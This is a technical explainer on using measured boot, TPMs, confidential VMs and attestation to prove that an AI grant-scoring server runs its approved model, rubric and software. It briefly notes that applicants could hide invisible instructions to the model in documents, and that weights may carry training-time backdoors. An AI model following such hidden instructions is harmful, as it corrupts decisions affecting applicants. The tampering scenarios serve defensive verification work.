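# Trusted execution and measured boot for AI systems: checking that the running decision code is the approved code

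## What has to be checked, and the tools for checking it

Measured boot and trusted execution are two ways for a computer to produce signed evidence of the software it has loaded. In measured boot, the computer records a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads while starting up. In trusted execution, the processor sets aside a protected region, runs code inside it and signs a statement identifying that code. An outside party can compare the evidence with a published list of approved software. This comparison matters for AI systems that help make decisions about people, because someone can change such a system after its approval and the change may not show in its outputs.

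Suppose a public agency scores grant applications with a language model of 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a GPU server it rents from a hosting company. The agency tested one version of the model, wrote a scoring rubric and a prompt, and approved all three. Months later it refuses an application, and the applicant asks whether the approved software produced the score. The agency may not know, because an intruder could have altered the scoring program, an administrator at the hosting company could have swapped the model file, or the agency's own staff could have loaded last year's rubric by mistake.

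Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, examines nearly this case. The agency has good reason to keep the model and the rubric from applicants, who could otherwise write for the model instead of for scientific merit, so the check also has to work without disclosing either.

The agency in the example runs the model itself because the hosted services it could have called instead would have given it no hardware evidence to show the applicant. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models while they run, rated the underlying hardware protection as production-grade. But it found that Google's and Amazon's hosted-model services did not expose that protection to customers, and that Anthropic and OpenAI documented no equivalent.

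### Why a program's report about itself settles nothing

The obvious test is to have the scoring program identify itself with a *hash*, a short fixed-length value computed from data. In practice, the hash changes if any bit of the data changes. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte hash whether the input is a one-page rubric or a model's 8 billion parameters, which take up roughly 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. The agency could publish the hash of the approved program, and an auditor could have the running program hash its own files and send back the result.

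This fails because whoever changes the program can also change the part that reports the hash. The altered program can store the old hash and return it on request, and the auditor will see a match. A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone can check with the matching public key; if the message changes, the check fails. Adding a signature does not solve the problem by itself, because if the private key sits in a file the program can read, the altered program can sign the old hash.

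If a lower layer of software checks the program, that layer has to be trusted too. The operating system could hash the program's files, but an administrator controls the operating system. Attackers can also target the firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US standards institute NIST, describes LoJax, firmware malware discovered in 2018 that persisted even when the owner reinstalled the operating system. Bursell similarly argues in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* that a customer who does not trust a machine's operator learns nothing from the operator's assurance that the customer's program is protected.

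Something other than the program must compute the program's hash before the program gets control. The key that signs the hash must be kept where neither the program nor the administrator can make it sign arbitrary data. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the internet standards community's reference description of such checks. In its rule for layered systems, claims about a component normally come from the layer that started earlier, not from the component itself.

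### The parts of a check

A *measurement* is the hash of a component, recorded before the machine uses that component. Bartock and colleagues apply the term to configuration files as well as programs, which matters because changing a prompt can change scores, just as changing the model can. The *baseline* is the approved set of software, model files and settings, identified by their hashes. A *reference value* is the measurement the baseline should produce, published for comparison. The agency can publish the hash of a rubric without revealing the rubric itself, which opens the process to checking without giving applicants a guide to the scoring.

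Every chain of measurements begins with a component called the *root of trust*, which everyone has to assume is correct because nothing beneath it checks it. Manufacturers often put it in read-only memory, where attackers cannot rewrite it but the manufacturer cannot repair it either, so Bartock and colleagues advise keeping it as small as possible. The *trusted computing base* includes the root of trust and all other hardware and software that must be correct for the guarantee to hold.

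The *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM) is a chip or firmware component that stores measurements and signs them. Software cannot write to its measurement registers directly, as the network-equipment maker Juniper explains. It can only combine a new value with the existing one, so malicious code that starts late cannot erase the record of what started before it. The TPM does not examine software itself. Other components send it the measurements, and it will sign false values if the component sending them is corrupt.

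A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a machine whose code and memory should be out of reach of the *host*, meaning the machine's operator and the operator's software, including the firmware and the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines). The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that promotes the technology, calls for some assurance that outsiders cannot view the data in use, alter the data, or alter the code (*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing*, 2022). A *confidential VM* is a whole virtual machine run inside a TEE. By the Consortium's comparison, a typical TPM, unlike a TEE, protects only its own keys and cannot run arbitrary programs. It can hold a record that the grant-scoring program started, but it cannot protect that program's memory while it runs.

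Both devices can produce an *attestation report*, a statement of measurements signed with a key that traces back to the hardware maker. A TEE's report also includes hardware details such as the processor model and firmware version, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency.

The *verifier* is the party or program that checks the report against the reference values. Bicakci describes three tests:

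- The signature leads back to the processor maker.
- The measurement matches the reference value.
- The report contains a fresh random number that the checking party supplied, so nobody can replay an old report.

Bicakci also wants someone other than the agency to run the verifier. A passing result is only as good as the verifier's own list, so *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts the verifier as part of the trusted computing base. A failed check also has to have consequences. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, which maintains the TPM specification, warns that a verifier that only writes to a log nobody reads does nothing for security. The grant agency could, for instance, set its case system to reject any score that arrives without a passing report.

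### Secure boot and measured boot

People often confuse two ways of starting a machine, partly because their names vary. *Secure boot* blocks components that lack an accepted signature. *Measured boot* records a measurement of each component, whether or not anyone approved it. *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain*, a firmware tutorial, also calls secure boot "verified boot" and measured boot "trusted boot".

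If an intruder replaces the kernel, the core of the grant server's operating system, with a home-made one, secure boot stops the machine because the new kernel has no accepted signature. Measured boot alone lets the machine start and go on scoring applications until a verifier checks the record. If the hosting company instead installs an older kernel that has a known security hole but was genuinely signed by its maker, secure boot accepts it unless somebody has revoked that version, because the signature only identifies who released the kernel. A verifier comparing measurements will see at once that the hash is wrong, since the hash identifies the exact kernel.

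A well-run server uses both secure boot and measured boot, but for the applicant's question the bigger difference between them is who can see the result. Secure boot acts inside the machine, so on its own it leaves outsiders with only the operator's word that it was switched on. Measured boot leaves a record that somebody else can check. As Juniper points out, measured boot does not stop a bad start-up, so nobody can rely on the resulting operating system to report the hashes. The record therefore has to be stored in the TPM and signed by it.

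The contrast dates from around 2000, when an industry group, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, was specifying the first TPMs. *Secure Boot and Authenticated Boot Processes*, from a book on the alliance's design, already distinguishes a boot that may end in any state, provided the record shows it, from one that cancels start-up at any departure from the expected sequence. By 2010, according to *Trust Extension For Commodity Computers*, manufacturers had sold more than 350 million computers with a TPM, and the NSA reports that the US defence department now requires one on many of its devices. Isolation came later, with Intel's SGX in the 2010s. SGX protected part of a single program, which forced developers to restructure their software, and ANSSI notes that it did not support GPUs. AMD, and then Intel and Arm, moved to confidential VMs, which run existing programs unmodified. NVIDIA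 brought GPUs into the protected area with its Hopper generation, announced in 2022. Without that step, a confidential VM would have been of limited use for a language model that does most of its computing on the GPU.

### Four adversaries

Which of these tools the agency needs depends on which attackers it needs to guard against. A *remote intruder* breaks in over the network and takes over software on the server. The *host* already controls the server through the firmware, the hypervisor and the administrator's account. *Someone with physical access* can open the case, attach a device to the memory or attack the chip itself. *Someone in the supply chain* handles the hardware or software before the agency receives it. ANSSI uses a similar list, but its first attacker is another customer on the same physical server instead of a remote intruder.

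| Adversary | What they might do to the grant server | Tools aimed at them |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Replace the scoring program or the operating system | Secure boot; measured boot with a TPM |
| Host | Rewrite the model in memory, or start a different virtual machine | A TEE and its attestation report |
| Someone with physical access | Tap the memory, or extract a signing key from a chip | Memory encryption, in part; locks, guards and choice of site |
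| Someone in the supply chain | Add a hidden change to code or hardware before delivery | Reproducible builds and transparency logs for software; makers' certificates and delivery checks for hardware |

(A *reproducible build* is a build process by which anyone gets the same file, bit for bit, from the same source. A *transparency log* is a public append-only record in which nobody can remove or change an entry unnoticed.)

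The protection gets weaker down the table. Against the remote intruder, boot-time tools work well for changes that survive a restart but poorly for changes made in memory after boot. ANSSI calls confidential computing the only hardware-based protection available against the host of a rented server, but concludes that it is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. The agency still recommends it as an extra layer of defence.

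The sources disagree somewhat about physical access. The Confidential Computing Consortium says the technology should address basic physical attacks, such as monitoring the memory bus, and excludes only sophisticated ones that need long or invasive access. ANSSI notes that the hardware vendors' own security targets exclude physical attacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, agrees with ANSSI that TEEs are not designed to be secure against a physical attacker, so anyone relying on one has to assess its surroundings separately. TPMs have the same gap. Parno, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, attributes their low price partly to the decision to secure them only against software attacks. Physical access matters in the example because the hosting company also owns the building, so its staff have both administrator access to the host and physical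 access to the hardware.

If someone in the supply chain slipped a hidden change into the software before the agency set its baseline, the measurement will still match, because the agency approved the tampered version.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The tools described here check only whether the running code is the approved code. They do not check whether the approved code is good or whether a decision was right, though an applicant who hears that the system "passed attestation" could take it to mean any of these. The check is still useful. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes attestation as proof that the expected program is running unmodified, even though the verifier cannot inspect the machine.

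The quality of the approved code depends on work done before approval. A poorly trained model, or a rubric that subtly favours one style of proposal, will produce what Bicakci calls "attestable but poor evaluations" even when applied consistently. A matching hash also doesn't show that the code is harmless. Xie and colleagues accept a measurement as a sign of known-good code only when it can be traced to source code that someone has audited and others can rebuild. The Trusted Computing Group likewise considers a hash meaningless to customers unless an audit or public scrutiny supports it.

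Whether the decision was right has to be judged separately for each application. A sound model can still misjudge an unusual proposal. An applicant can also put instructions to the model in a document as invisible text, and the approved code may follow them while running exactly as approved. In Bicakci's design, a human panel therefore makes the funding decision, with the model's score as one input.

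If the measurement does not match that of the approved code, a refused applicant has grounds for appeal without having to show that the proposal deserved a better score. If it does match, and a signed record ties the score to the measured software, any complaint has to be about the rubric, the model or the panel's judgement.

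## Defining the baseline: which files count and how their hashes are published

A verifier needs a list to compare measurements with, and somebody has to decide what goes on it. On the grant server, an application's score depends on the prompt, the program that runs the model, how the server splits the applicant's text into pieces, and all the software underneath, as well as on the model file. If the list omits any of these, anyone who can alter the omitted part can change scores and still pass the check.

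### What can change a score

| Component, from the bottom up | Is its hash usually in the baseline? | What someone could do if it were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Yes | Take over everything that starts later |
| Boot loader, which loads the kernel | Yes, where the machine uses one | Start a different kernel |
| Kernel and its command line (settings it reads at start-up) | Yes | Switch off disk checks, or start from another disk |
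| Container image, a package of the scoring program and its libraries | Yes, often through a hash in a settings file | Replace the scoring program |
| Inference engine, the program that runs the model | Yes, inside the container image | Cut long applications short, or alter the model's output |
| Model weights | Only if the operator adds them, because they load after boot | Substitute a retrained model, or a cheaper compressed one |
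| Adapters, small files of extra weights that adjust a model | Only if the operator adds them | Favour one kind of proposal without touching the main weights |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered pieces a model reads | Yes, if it shares a package with the weights | Make the model misread chosen words |
| System prompt, including the rubric | It varies | Change the scoring criteria |
| Sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the output | It varies; some systems take them from each request | Make scores erratic |
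| Output filters | It varies | Block or rewrite scores after the model has produced them |

The baseline usually includes the lower layers because the machine measures them anyway. When a confidential VM starts, the processor records a *launch measurement*, a hash of the VM's initial contents. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a service that runs WhatsApp's AI features, such as message summaries, in confidential VMs. Its launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's command line and a small starter file system. The starter file system contains the hash of the main file system and checks the main file system against it. Software in the main file system then checks the containers, models and prompts as they load, and adds their hashes to the evidence.

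Even a careful design can leave an input unmeasured. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives two examples. The service's VMs loaded environment variables (named settings that programs read at startup) from a file after the measurement was taken. An insider at Meta could have set one of these variables to make programs load a malicious library. The VMs also accepted unmeasured ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system, so a hostile hypervisor could have defined a fake device with access to the VM's memory. In both cases, the attestation report would still have passed.

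Meta fixed both before launch by restricting what the variables may contain and having its boot loader check the tables. The auditors' rule is to measure every input or treat it as hostile, so the grant agency has to review everything the server reads, not just the files it thinks of as software. Even a weight file can contain code. Trail of Bits' full audit, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), reports that the servers stored models as pickle files, a Python format that can run commands when a program opens the file.

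Practice differs most on prompts and settings. Meta logs hashes of its system prompts and of the thresholds for its integrity checks, and NCC Group (2025) included the proofs for prompts in its audit of the service. In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the first description of the cloud service behind the iPhone's AI features, the user's device sends the choice of model and the inference parameters with each request. That suits a personal assistant, but in the grant example the agency sends the requests and could use different settings for different applicants. The agency would do better to put the prompt, rubric and sampling settings in one file, include that file in the baseline, and have the scoring program ignore any settings sent with a request.

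Publishing the hash of a secret file carries a small risk, because anyone who guesses the contents can confirm the guess by hashing it. Nobody is likely to guess a whole rubric word for word, but a file that holds only the sampling settings may have a few hundred plausible versions. The agency can prevent such guessing by adding a long random value to the file before hashing it.

### Rebuilding the software

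If the agency publishes the scoring program's source code and the hash of the finished program, an auditor can read the source and check the hash but cannot tell whether the program was built from that source. For this reason, the subtitle of the FOSDEM talk *Reproducible builds for confidential computing* (2024) calls remote attestation "worthless" without reproducible builds. A list of the software's components does not solve this problem, because a builder can publish a harmless-looking list and still put malware in the image (Lebon, *Reproducible builds in Project Hummingbird*, 2026).

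A reproducible build lets the auditor check the connection directly:

1. The developer publishes the source and identifies the exact version, usually by its git commit, a hash that stands for one state of the code.
2. The developer fixes the build environment, including the compiler, the base container image and the exact version of every library.
3. The developer builds the program and publishes its hash, along with a manifest of those inputs.
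4. An outsider fetches the same inputs, runs the same build and hashes the result.
5. If the hashes match, the published program came from the published source. If they differ, somebody has to find out why.

The manifest for a reproducible build can be short. In Microsoft's *Reproducible Build* instructions for CCF, its framework for confidential services, the manifest names a container image, a snapshot time and a git commit, and a script uses these to reproduce the build.

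Most mismatches have ordinary causes. Build tools write the current time into files, so two builds a minute apart get different hashes even if their instructions are identical. Developers usually fix this by setting all timestamps to one fixed date. Archive tools may pack files in whatever order the disk returns them, which differs between machines, so the build has to sort them first. A build that uses the latest version of a library will get a different one once the library is updated. Developers avoid this by pinning each dependency to a version and a hash, or by taking all packages from a dated snapshot of the package archive.

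Large systems are still hard to reproduce. Trail of Bits reported that outsiders could not reproduce WhatsApp's VM image, which made independent review harder. Lilly's *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE* (2026) describes a proof of concept for the kernel, which is only one layer of that image. Flashbots' *Building Trust Through Reproducibility* describes whole confidential-VM images that anyone can rebuild bit for bit, with lighter checks for people who have less time.

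Unlike code, model weights cannot be recompiled. Training the 8-billion-parameter model again would be expensive and would almost certainly give different bits. Outsiders can only reproduce the packaging, which confirms that the server has the weights the publisher released, but not that those weights are free of backdoors planted during training.

### One hash for 16 gigabytes

If the agency hashes the whole 16 GB weight file only once, before the server loads it, the host could alter the file after the check but before the inference engine reads it, because the host controls the disk. A *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree, lets the server check each small piece as it reads it, using a single published hash for the whole file.

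Linux has a built-in version called dm-verity. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page, it hashes the data in blocks, typically of 4,096 bytes. At 32 bytes each, 128 SHA-256 hashes fit in one block. dm-verity packs the hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats until one block is left. For 16 billion bytes of weights, the numbers work out as follows:

| Level | Number of 4,096-byte blocks |
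|---|---|
| Weight file | 3,906,250 |
| First level of hashes | 30,518 |
| Second level | 239 |
| Third level | 2 |
| Fourth level | 1 |

The hash of that last block is the *root hash*. When the inference engine reads part of the weights, the kernel hashes the data block and compares the result with the entry in the first level. It then hashes that first-level block, compares the result with the entry in the second level, and so on up to the root. This takes at most five hashes, each computed over a 4,096-byte block. If any comparison fails, the kernel returns an error instead of the data. The four levels of hashes add about 126 megabytes, or 0.8% of the file.

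Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves open models from confidential VMs, measured the same 0.8% overhead. It uses dm-verity because weights load too late for the launch measurement. A settings file contains the weights' root hash, and the kernel command line contains the hash of the settings file. Since the launch measurement covers both the command line and the kernel that enforces the check, it commits the VM to particular weights before the VM reads any of them.

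The baseline has to specify dm-verity's options as well as the root hash, because some options weaken the check. One verifies each data block only the first time the kernel reads it, which misses later tampering with a running machine's disk. Another logs corrupted blocks but lets the read go ahead. In Tinfoil's tests on a fast disk, full checking made loading take about 80% longer, but a server typically loads its model only once, when it starts. After that, the engine uses the copy in GPU memory, which dm-verity does not protect.

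### Signatures and public logs

Anyone can publish a list of hashes, so the agency signs its reference values and gives the verifier its public key. The model's publisher can do the same for the weights. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, recommends that whoever produces a model attach signed claims about it, so that users can first decide whether they trust the signer.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains one way to sign a model using Sigstore, an open-source signing service. A tool makes a manifest of the model and signs the manifest instead of the model files. In "keyless" signing, the developer does not have to guard a long-lived key. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the signature to an identity, and whoever downloads the model checks the signature and the identity.

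Tinfoil considers a signature too weak on its own, because software usually checks it only once, after the download. The signature helps the agency confirm before approval that it downloaded the right model, and the root hash ensures that the server loads that same model each time.

A signature also does not stop the agency, or an intruder who has stolen its key, from signing a second baseline and showing it only to the verifier. A transparency log makes that much harder to hide, provided the verifier rejects any baseline that is not in the log. The log's operator arranges the entries in a hash tree and signs its root. Xie and colleagues describe the two proofs that outsiders then need: an *inclusion proof*, which shows that an entry is in the log, and a *consistency proof*, which shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in the older one. For a log with a million entries,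 in a tree that joins hashes in pairs, an inclusion proof needs only about 20 hashes.

Some logs don't use a hash tree. Meta's log, run by the internet company Cloudflare, is a plain list of timestamped and signed hashes, so outsiders have to rely more on Cloudflare not to rewrite it. As the Trusted Computing Group notes, a log only prevents an operator from hiding a malicious build after deploying it. It doesn't ensure that anyone reads the software.

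### What Tinfoil and Apple let outsiders check

Tinfoil's technical documentation describes a public repository for each deployment, with a settings file that pins the firmware, VM image, containers and weights. When the company tags a new release, an automated GitHub job computes the measurements that the hardware should report, signs them through Sigstore and enters them in Sigstore's log. The customer's software compares these measurements with those in the running VM's attestation report before sending any data.

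An outsider can rebuild the VM image byte for byte. Someone who skips the rebuild is trusting GitHub's build machines. The packaging tool, Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026), is also open source, so anyone can download a public model from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, package it and compare root hashes. For a private model, outsiders can confirm only that the weights have not changed since they last checked. Billing and account management remain closed, but according to Tinfoil they never receive prompts or responses.

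Apple also records the measurements of all its server code in an append-only log, and a user's device will not send data to a server whose software is not listed there. Apple promised to publish each production image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if relevant software updates come out first. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log, downloading a release and running it in a virtual machine on a Mac with demonstration models. Apple releases source code for only some components, under a limited-use licence.

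They can therefore confirm that the published program is the one Apple runs, and reverse-engineer it, but they cannot rebuild all of it from source. flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a hostile blog post, makes this its main complaint. The complaint is partly fair, but researchers can learn a good deal from binaries, and Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* repeats the promise to publish all binaries for the service's 2026 extension to Google's data centres.

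The grant agency could follow Tinfoil for the server software, since none of it needs to be secret. The rubric and any private fine-tuning of the model would need something closer to Meta's arrangement, which logs the hashes of models and system prompts but keeps the files private. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could then check the files against the logged hashes.

### A precedent from vehicle approval

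Carmakers already have to keep a register of approved software. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), in force since January 2021, covers vehicle approval with regard to software updates. It uses an identifier called the RXSWIN, where X is the number of the regulation a system has to meet. UL, a testing company, gives the example of steering, which falls under Regulation 79. The manufacturer's identifier begins with "RX79", and the rest specifies the version of the steering software.

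The regulation's text, which Glama reproduces, also defines "integrity validation data" as data used to detect errors or changes, such as checksums and hash values. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explains that for each update the manufacturer must record the purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it affects any approved requirement, and confirmation that it passed adequate testing.

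The manufacturer assigns the RXSWIN as a label rather than computing it from the software. A car with altered steering code could therefore still report the approved number, just as an altered program could report the approved hash as its own. This makes the regulation a better guide to keeping records than to proving which software is running. The agency could copy its requirement to state, for every update, whether it affects what was approved. A new tokenizer might change scores, for example, though a kernel patch probably wouldn't.

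### Replacing an approved baseline

The grant server will need security fixes, so its first baseline will not last long. Meta, for instance, releases a new base VM image every week. For each release it archives the file for researchers, submits the hash to the log and receives a signed confirmation. It then starts new VMs with the new software, sends new traffic to them and shuts the old ones down. During the changeover both versions are valid. For grants it would be fairer to change the software between funding rounds, so that the same version scores all the competing applications, unless a security fix is too urgent to wait.

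Withdrawing the old baseline is harder than adding the new one, because nobody can delete an entry from an append-only log. Meta gives each kind of file an expiry period, on the order of weeks for VM images and months for models. It also publishes a revocation list every three hours for anything it needs to withdraw early. Each signature on the list lasts 24 hours, so a host that holds back the latest list can keep a withdrawn version in use for about a day at most. Expiry only works if the clock is right, and a hostile host could try to turn it back. Meta's VMs therefore use a processor counter that the hypervisor cannot influence, set from an authenticated time service.

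Tinfoil's approach is simpler. The component that forwards requests to its models looks up the latest release for each model and accepts only servers that match it, so after a new release it rejects servers still running the old one.

Either method will stop the grant server from producing new scores with old software, but appeals depend on the old baselines. An applicant who was refused in March needs to know whether the server matched the baseline that was valid in March, even if the agency has since replaced it. The agency should therefore keep every old baseline, along with the dates it was valid and the reason it was withdrawn. If a baseline was withdrawn because of a flaw that could have altered scores, the agency may have to rescore the applications it processed under that baseline.

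## Measuring the machine as it boots

Measured boot records what the grant server actually loads, while the baseline lists what it should load. The method depends on a rule in the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) that a program must measure the next program before handing over control to it.

### From power-on to the scoring service

On a typical Linux server, start-up goes like this:

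1. The processor resets and runs the first piece of firmware, which is the root of trust. This code starts the TPM, records its own version and measures the rest of the firmware.
2. The firmware measures its settings, the secure boot certificates and any start-up drivers stored on plug-in cards.
3. The firmware records a separator to mark the end of its own stage, then measures and starts the first boot loader. On many Linux servers this is shim, a small program that Microsoft signs. Shim measures and starts the main boot loader, GRUB.
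4. GRUB measures the commands it runs, the kernel command line and every file it reads, including the kernel. It then starts the kernel.
5. The kernel starts systemd, the program that launches services on most Linux distributions. If the operator has switched on the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), the kernel also measures selected files before programs use them.
6. systemd starts the container with the inference engine, which loads the model.

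By default, the chain of measurements usually stops at the kernel. The agency can extend it to the model with Tinfoil's method, which puts a hash that leads to the weights on the kernel command line. GRUB then measures that hash along with the rest of the command line.

### How a register accumulates measurements

The TPM's measurement registers are called *Platform Configuration Registers* (PCRs), and a typical TPM has 24. To *extend* a register with a new measurement, the TPM applies this rule:

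new PCR = H(old PCR || measurement)

H is a hash function and || means joining two values end to end. With SHA-256, the TPM appends the 32-byte measurement to the 32 bytes in the register, hashes all 64 bytes and stores the 32-byte result back in the register. The register stays the same size however many measurements go into it. The registers used during boot normally start at zero and return to zero only when the whole machine restarts.

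Different registers cover different parts of the boot. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry*, a list kept by Linux developers, gives the usual assignments:

| PCR | What goes into it | Ordinary events that change it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Firmware code | Firmware update |
| 1 | Firmware settings and hardware configuration | New processor or memory |
| 2 | Drivers on plug-in cards | New or updated card |
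| 4 | Boot loaders | Boot loader update |
| 5 | Disk partition table | Repartitioning |
| 7 | Secure boot state and certificates | New certificate or revocation |
| 8 | GRUB's commands and the kernel command line | Changed start-up settings |
| 9 | Files GRUB reads, including the kernel | Kernel update |
| 10 | Files measured by IMA | Different files in use |
| 11 | Unified kernel image, if the server uses one | Kernel update |
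| 14 | Extra certificates and hashes that shim accepts | Operator adds a key |

The specification forbids serial numbers in PCR 1 so that identical machines can share one value, but the UAPI Group notes that the register typically contains them. The agency therefore can't assume that two identical servers will produce the same PCR 1 value.

A *unified kernel image* is a single file that holds the kernel, its starter file system and usually its command line. Hashes of these components go into PCR 11. This makes prediction easier because the agency can calculate the expected hashes from the file before any server has started it.

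### A toy calculation

A much weaker function, H(p, m) = (10p + m) mod 97, shows how the rule works. It multiplies the old value p by 10, adds the measurement m, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose the approved firmware, boot loader and kernel have the measurements 12, 45 and 80.

The register starts at 0, so the first measurement makes it 12. The second gives 10 × 12 + 45 = 165, which leaves a remainder of 68 when divided by 97. The third gives 10 × 68 + 80 = 760, which leaves 81. The agency would publish 81 as the reference value.

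| What happened | Measurements | Register after each |
|---|---|---|
| Approved boot | 12, 45, 80 | 12, 68, **81** |
| Someone altered the boot loader | 12, 46, 80 | 12, 69, **91** |
| The first two came in the wrong order | 45, 12, 80 | 45, 74, **44** |
| Altered boot loader sends a forged last measurement | 12, 46, 70 | 12, 69, **81** |

Changing one measurement by 1, or changing the order of the measurements, changes the final value. The last row shows an attack. The altered boot loader cannot remove the 46, but it now controls what the TPM receives next. It can work backwards from the approved value, 81. Since 10 × 69 leaves 11, it has to add 70. If it sends 70 as the kernel's measurement, the register ends on the approved value.

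A real hash function has to make that last step impractical. Nobody knows how to work backwards through SHA-256, so the intruder would have to guess, which would take about 2^256 tries, a number with 78 digits. Sending the approved kernel's true measurement doesn't help either, because the wrong boot loader's measurement has already changed the register's value.

### Replaying the event log

A final value of 91 shows that something differs from the baseline, but not what. The machine therefore keeps an *event log*, a list of the individual measurements with a description of each. It keeps the log in ordinary memory because the TPM has little room. A verifier receives the log together with PCR values that the TPM has signed, and checks them as follows:

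1. Start from the register's initial value, normally zero.
2. Extend it with each measurement in the log, in order.
3. Compare the result with the signed PCR value.
4. Compare each measurement with the reference values.

An intruder who controls the server can edit the log but not the register. Suppose the altered boot loader has left the register at 91. If the intruder changes the 46 in the log back to 45, the replay gives 81 and fails at step 3. If the intruder deletes the entry, the replay gives 6 and also fails at step 3. If the intruder leaves the 46 in place, the replay gives 91 and passes step 3, but the check fails at step 4 because 46 isn't a reference value. The verifier can therefore use a log supplied by a machine it doesn't trust.

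Replay protects the measurements but not everything else in the log. Some entries, such as the header that identifies the log's format, never go into a PCR. A program's entry may also include the path the firmware loaded it from, which the program's hash doesn't cover. An intruder can change either without affecting the replay, so the verifier should identify software by its hash and treat the log's description of it as a hint.

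The verifier must also request all the logs. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) placed a recording program between virtual machines and their software TPMs to compare what each system sent to the TPM with what it logged. The study booted each NixOS Linux configuration 1,000 times, covering systemd versions from 2020 to 2025, and also tested Fedora, Ubuntu and Windows. The firmware's event log matched the measurements it was supposed to cover, but IMA and systemd's later services wrote theirs to two other files. A verifier with only the firmware's log could not have reproduced PCR 10, for example, even on an untouched machine.

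Timing can cause the same false alarm. If systemd adds a measurement after the server copies the log but before the TPM signs the registers, the log copy and the signed registers won't match. systemd locks its log file while it makes a measurement, and according to its manual, programs that collect evidence should lock the same file.

### Sealing a secret to the approved state

A remote verifier can reject a bad server, but the server may already hold the agency's secret rubric. *Sealing* ties a secret to chosen PCR values so that the TPM will release it only when the registers match. The agency could encrypt the disk that holds the rubric and seal the disk key to the PCR values of the approved boot. If someone starts a different kernel, the values will differ, so the TPM will not release the key and the rubric will stay encrypted.

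Timing also matters, because the registers keep changing during boot. BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, seals its key to PCRs 7 and 11 by default. *Not Discrete Enough* (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025) explains that Windows extends PCR 11 as soon as it has the key. No other program can then get the key from the TPM until the next restart, because PCR 11 no longer has the required value.

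Sealing a key requires more predictable register values than checking a log does. A verifier can interpret hundreds of IMA entries in an unexpected order because the log records each one. But the TPM releases a sealed key only if the registers hold the exact expected values, so one unplanned change can lock the agency out of its own disk. The UAPI Group describes a more flexible policy, under which the TPM accepts any PCR value signed with a chosen key. The agency could then sign the expected value for each new kernel before installing it. It should also keep a recovery key off the server.

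### Starting the chain later

The boot described so far uses *static* measurement, in which the chain starts when the machine resets and includes all the firmware. That is awkward on a rented server, because the hosting company chooses when to update the firmware and the agency probably can't inspect its source code.

*Dynamic* measurement, or late launch, starts a second chain after the machine is running. A special instruction puts the processor into a known state, measures a small piece of code and starts it. The TPM keeps these measurements in separate registers, PCRs 17 to 22, according to *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, a guide from the open-source firmware project TianoCore. Hardware reserves certain addresses for the processor's commands to the TPM, so ordinary software can't fake a late launch. The static and dynamic chains share a TPM but are otherwise independent.

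Late launch leaves the verifier with less code to recognise, but parts of the firmware still run beside the operating system. The launch software can also have flaws. Werling and colleagues cite 2018 research that found a way to forge PCR values through a bug in tboot, the most popular launch program for Intel's version of the technology. Its developers have since fixed the bug. A confidential VM's launch measurement also leaves out the earlier boot, but the processor rather than the TPM holds this measurement.

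### Harmless changes that break the match

Most mismatches on a well-run server will probably come from maintenance. Moving a card to another slot can change the order in which the firmware measures drivers, which changes PCR 2. Under older versions of the Trusted Computing Group's rules, leaving an unbootable disc in the drive changed PCR 4, although the machine ran nothing from it. Newer versions let manufacturers leave such events out.

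An update can also move a measurement to a different register. Systemd's boot loader, which some servers use instead of GRUB, recorded the measurement of the kernel command line in PCR 8 until version 251, released in 2022, and in PCR 12 after that. Lacko and Švenda found that it had been measuring the command line since 2016, although systemd's documentation first mentioned this in 2021. Anyone comparing only final values would have seen two registers change at once and had little idea why.

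A harmless update usually changes a few log entries, and the new hashes match a release from the software's maker. A verifier that works from the log can accept those entries and still reject anything else. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can cause AI hardware worth millions to be wrongly condemned. False alarms can also teach staff to approve mismatches without investigating them, which is arguably worse for the grant applicants.

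### The 2026 certificate change

The replacement of Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates is a harmless change on an unusually large scale. The certificates matter to Linux servers too, because most distributions rely on Microsoft's signature on shim. The three main ones expired in 2026, on dates that Microsoft (2026) described as hard deadlines:

| Certificate | Expired | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
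| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | 24 June 2026 | Changes to the lists of accepted and revoked signers |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | 27 June 2026 | Other makers' boot loaders, including shim |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | 19 October 2026 | The Windows boot loader |

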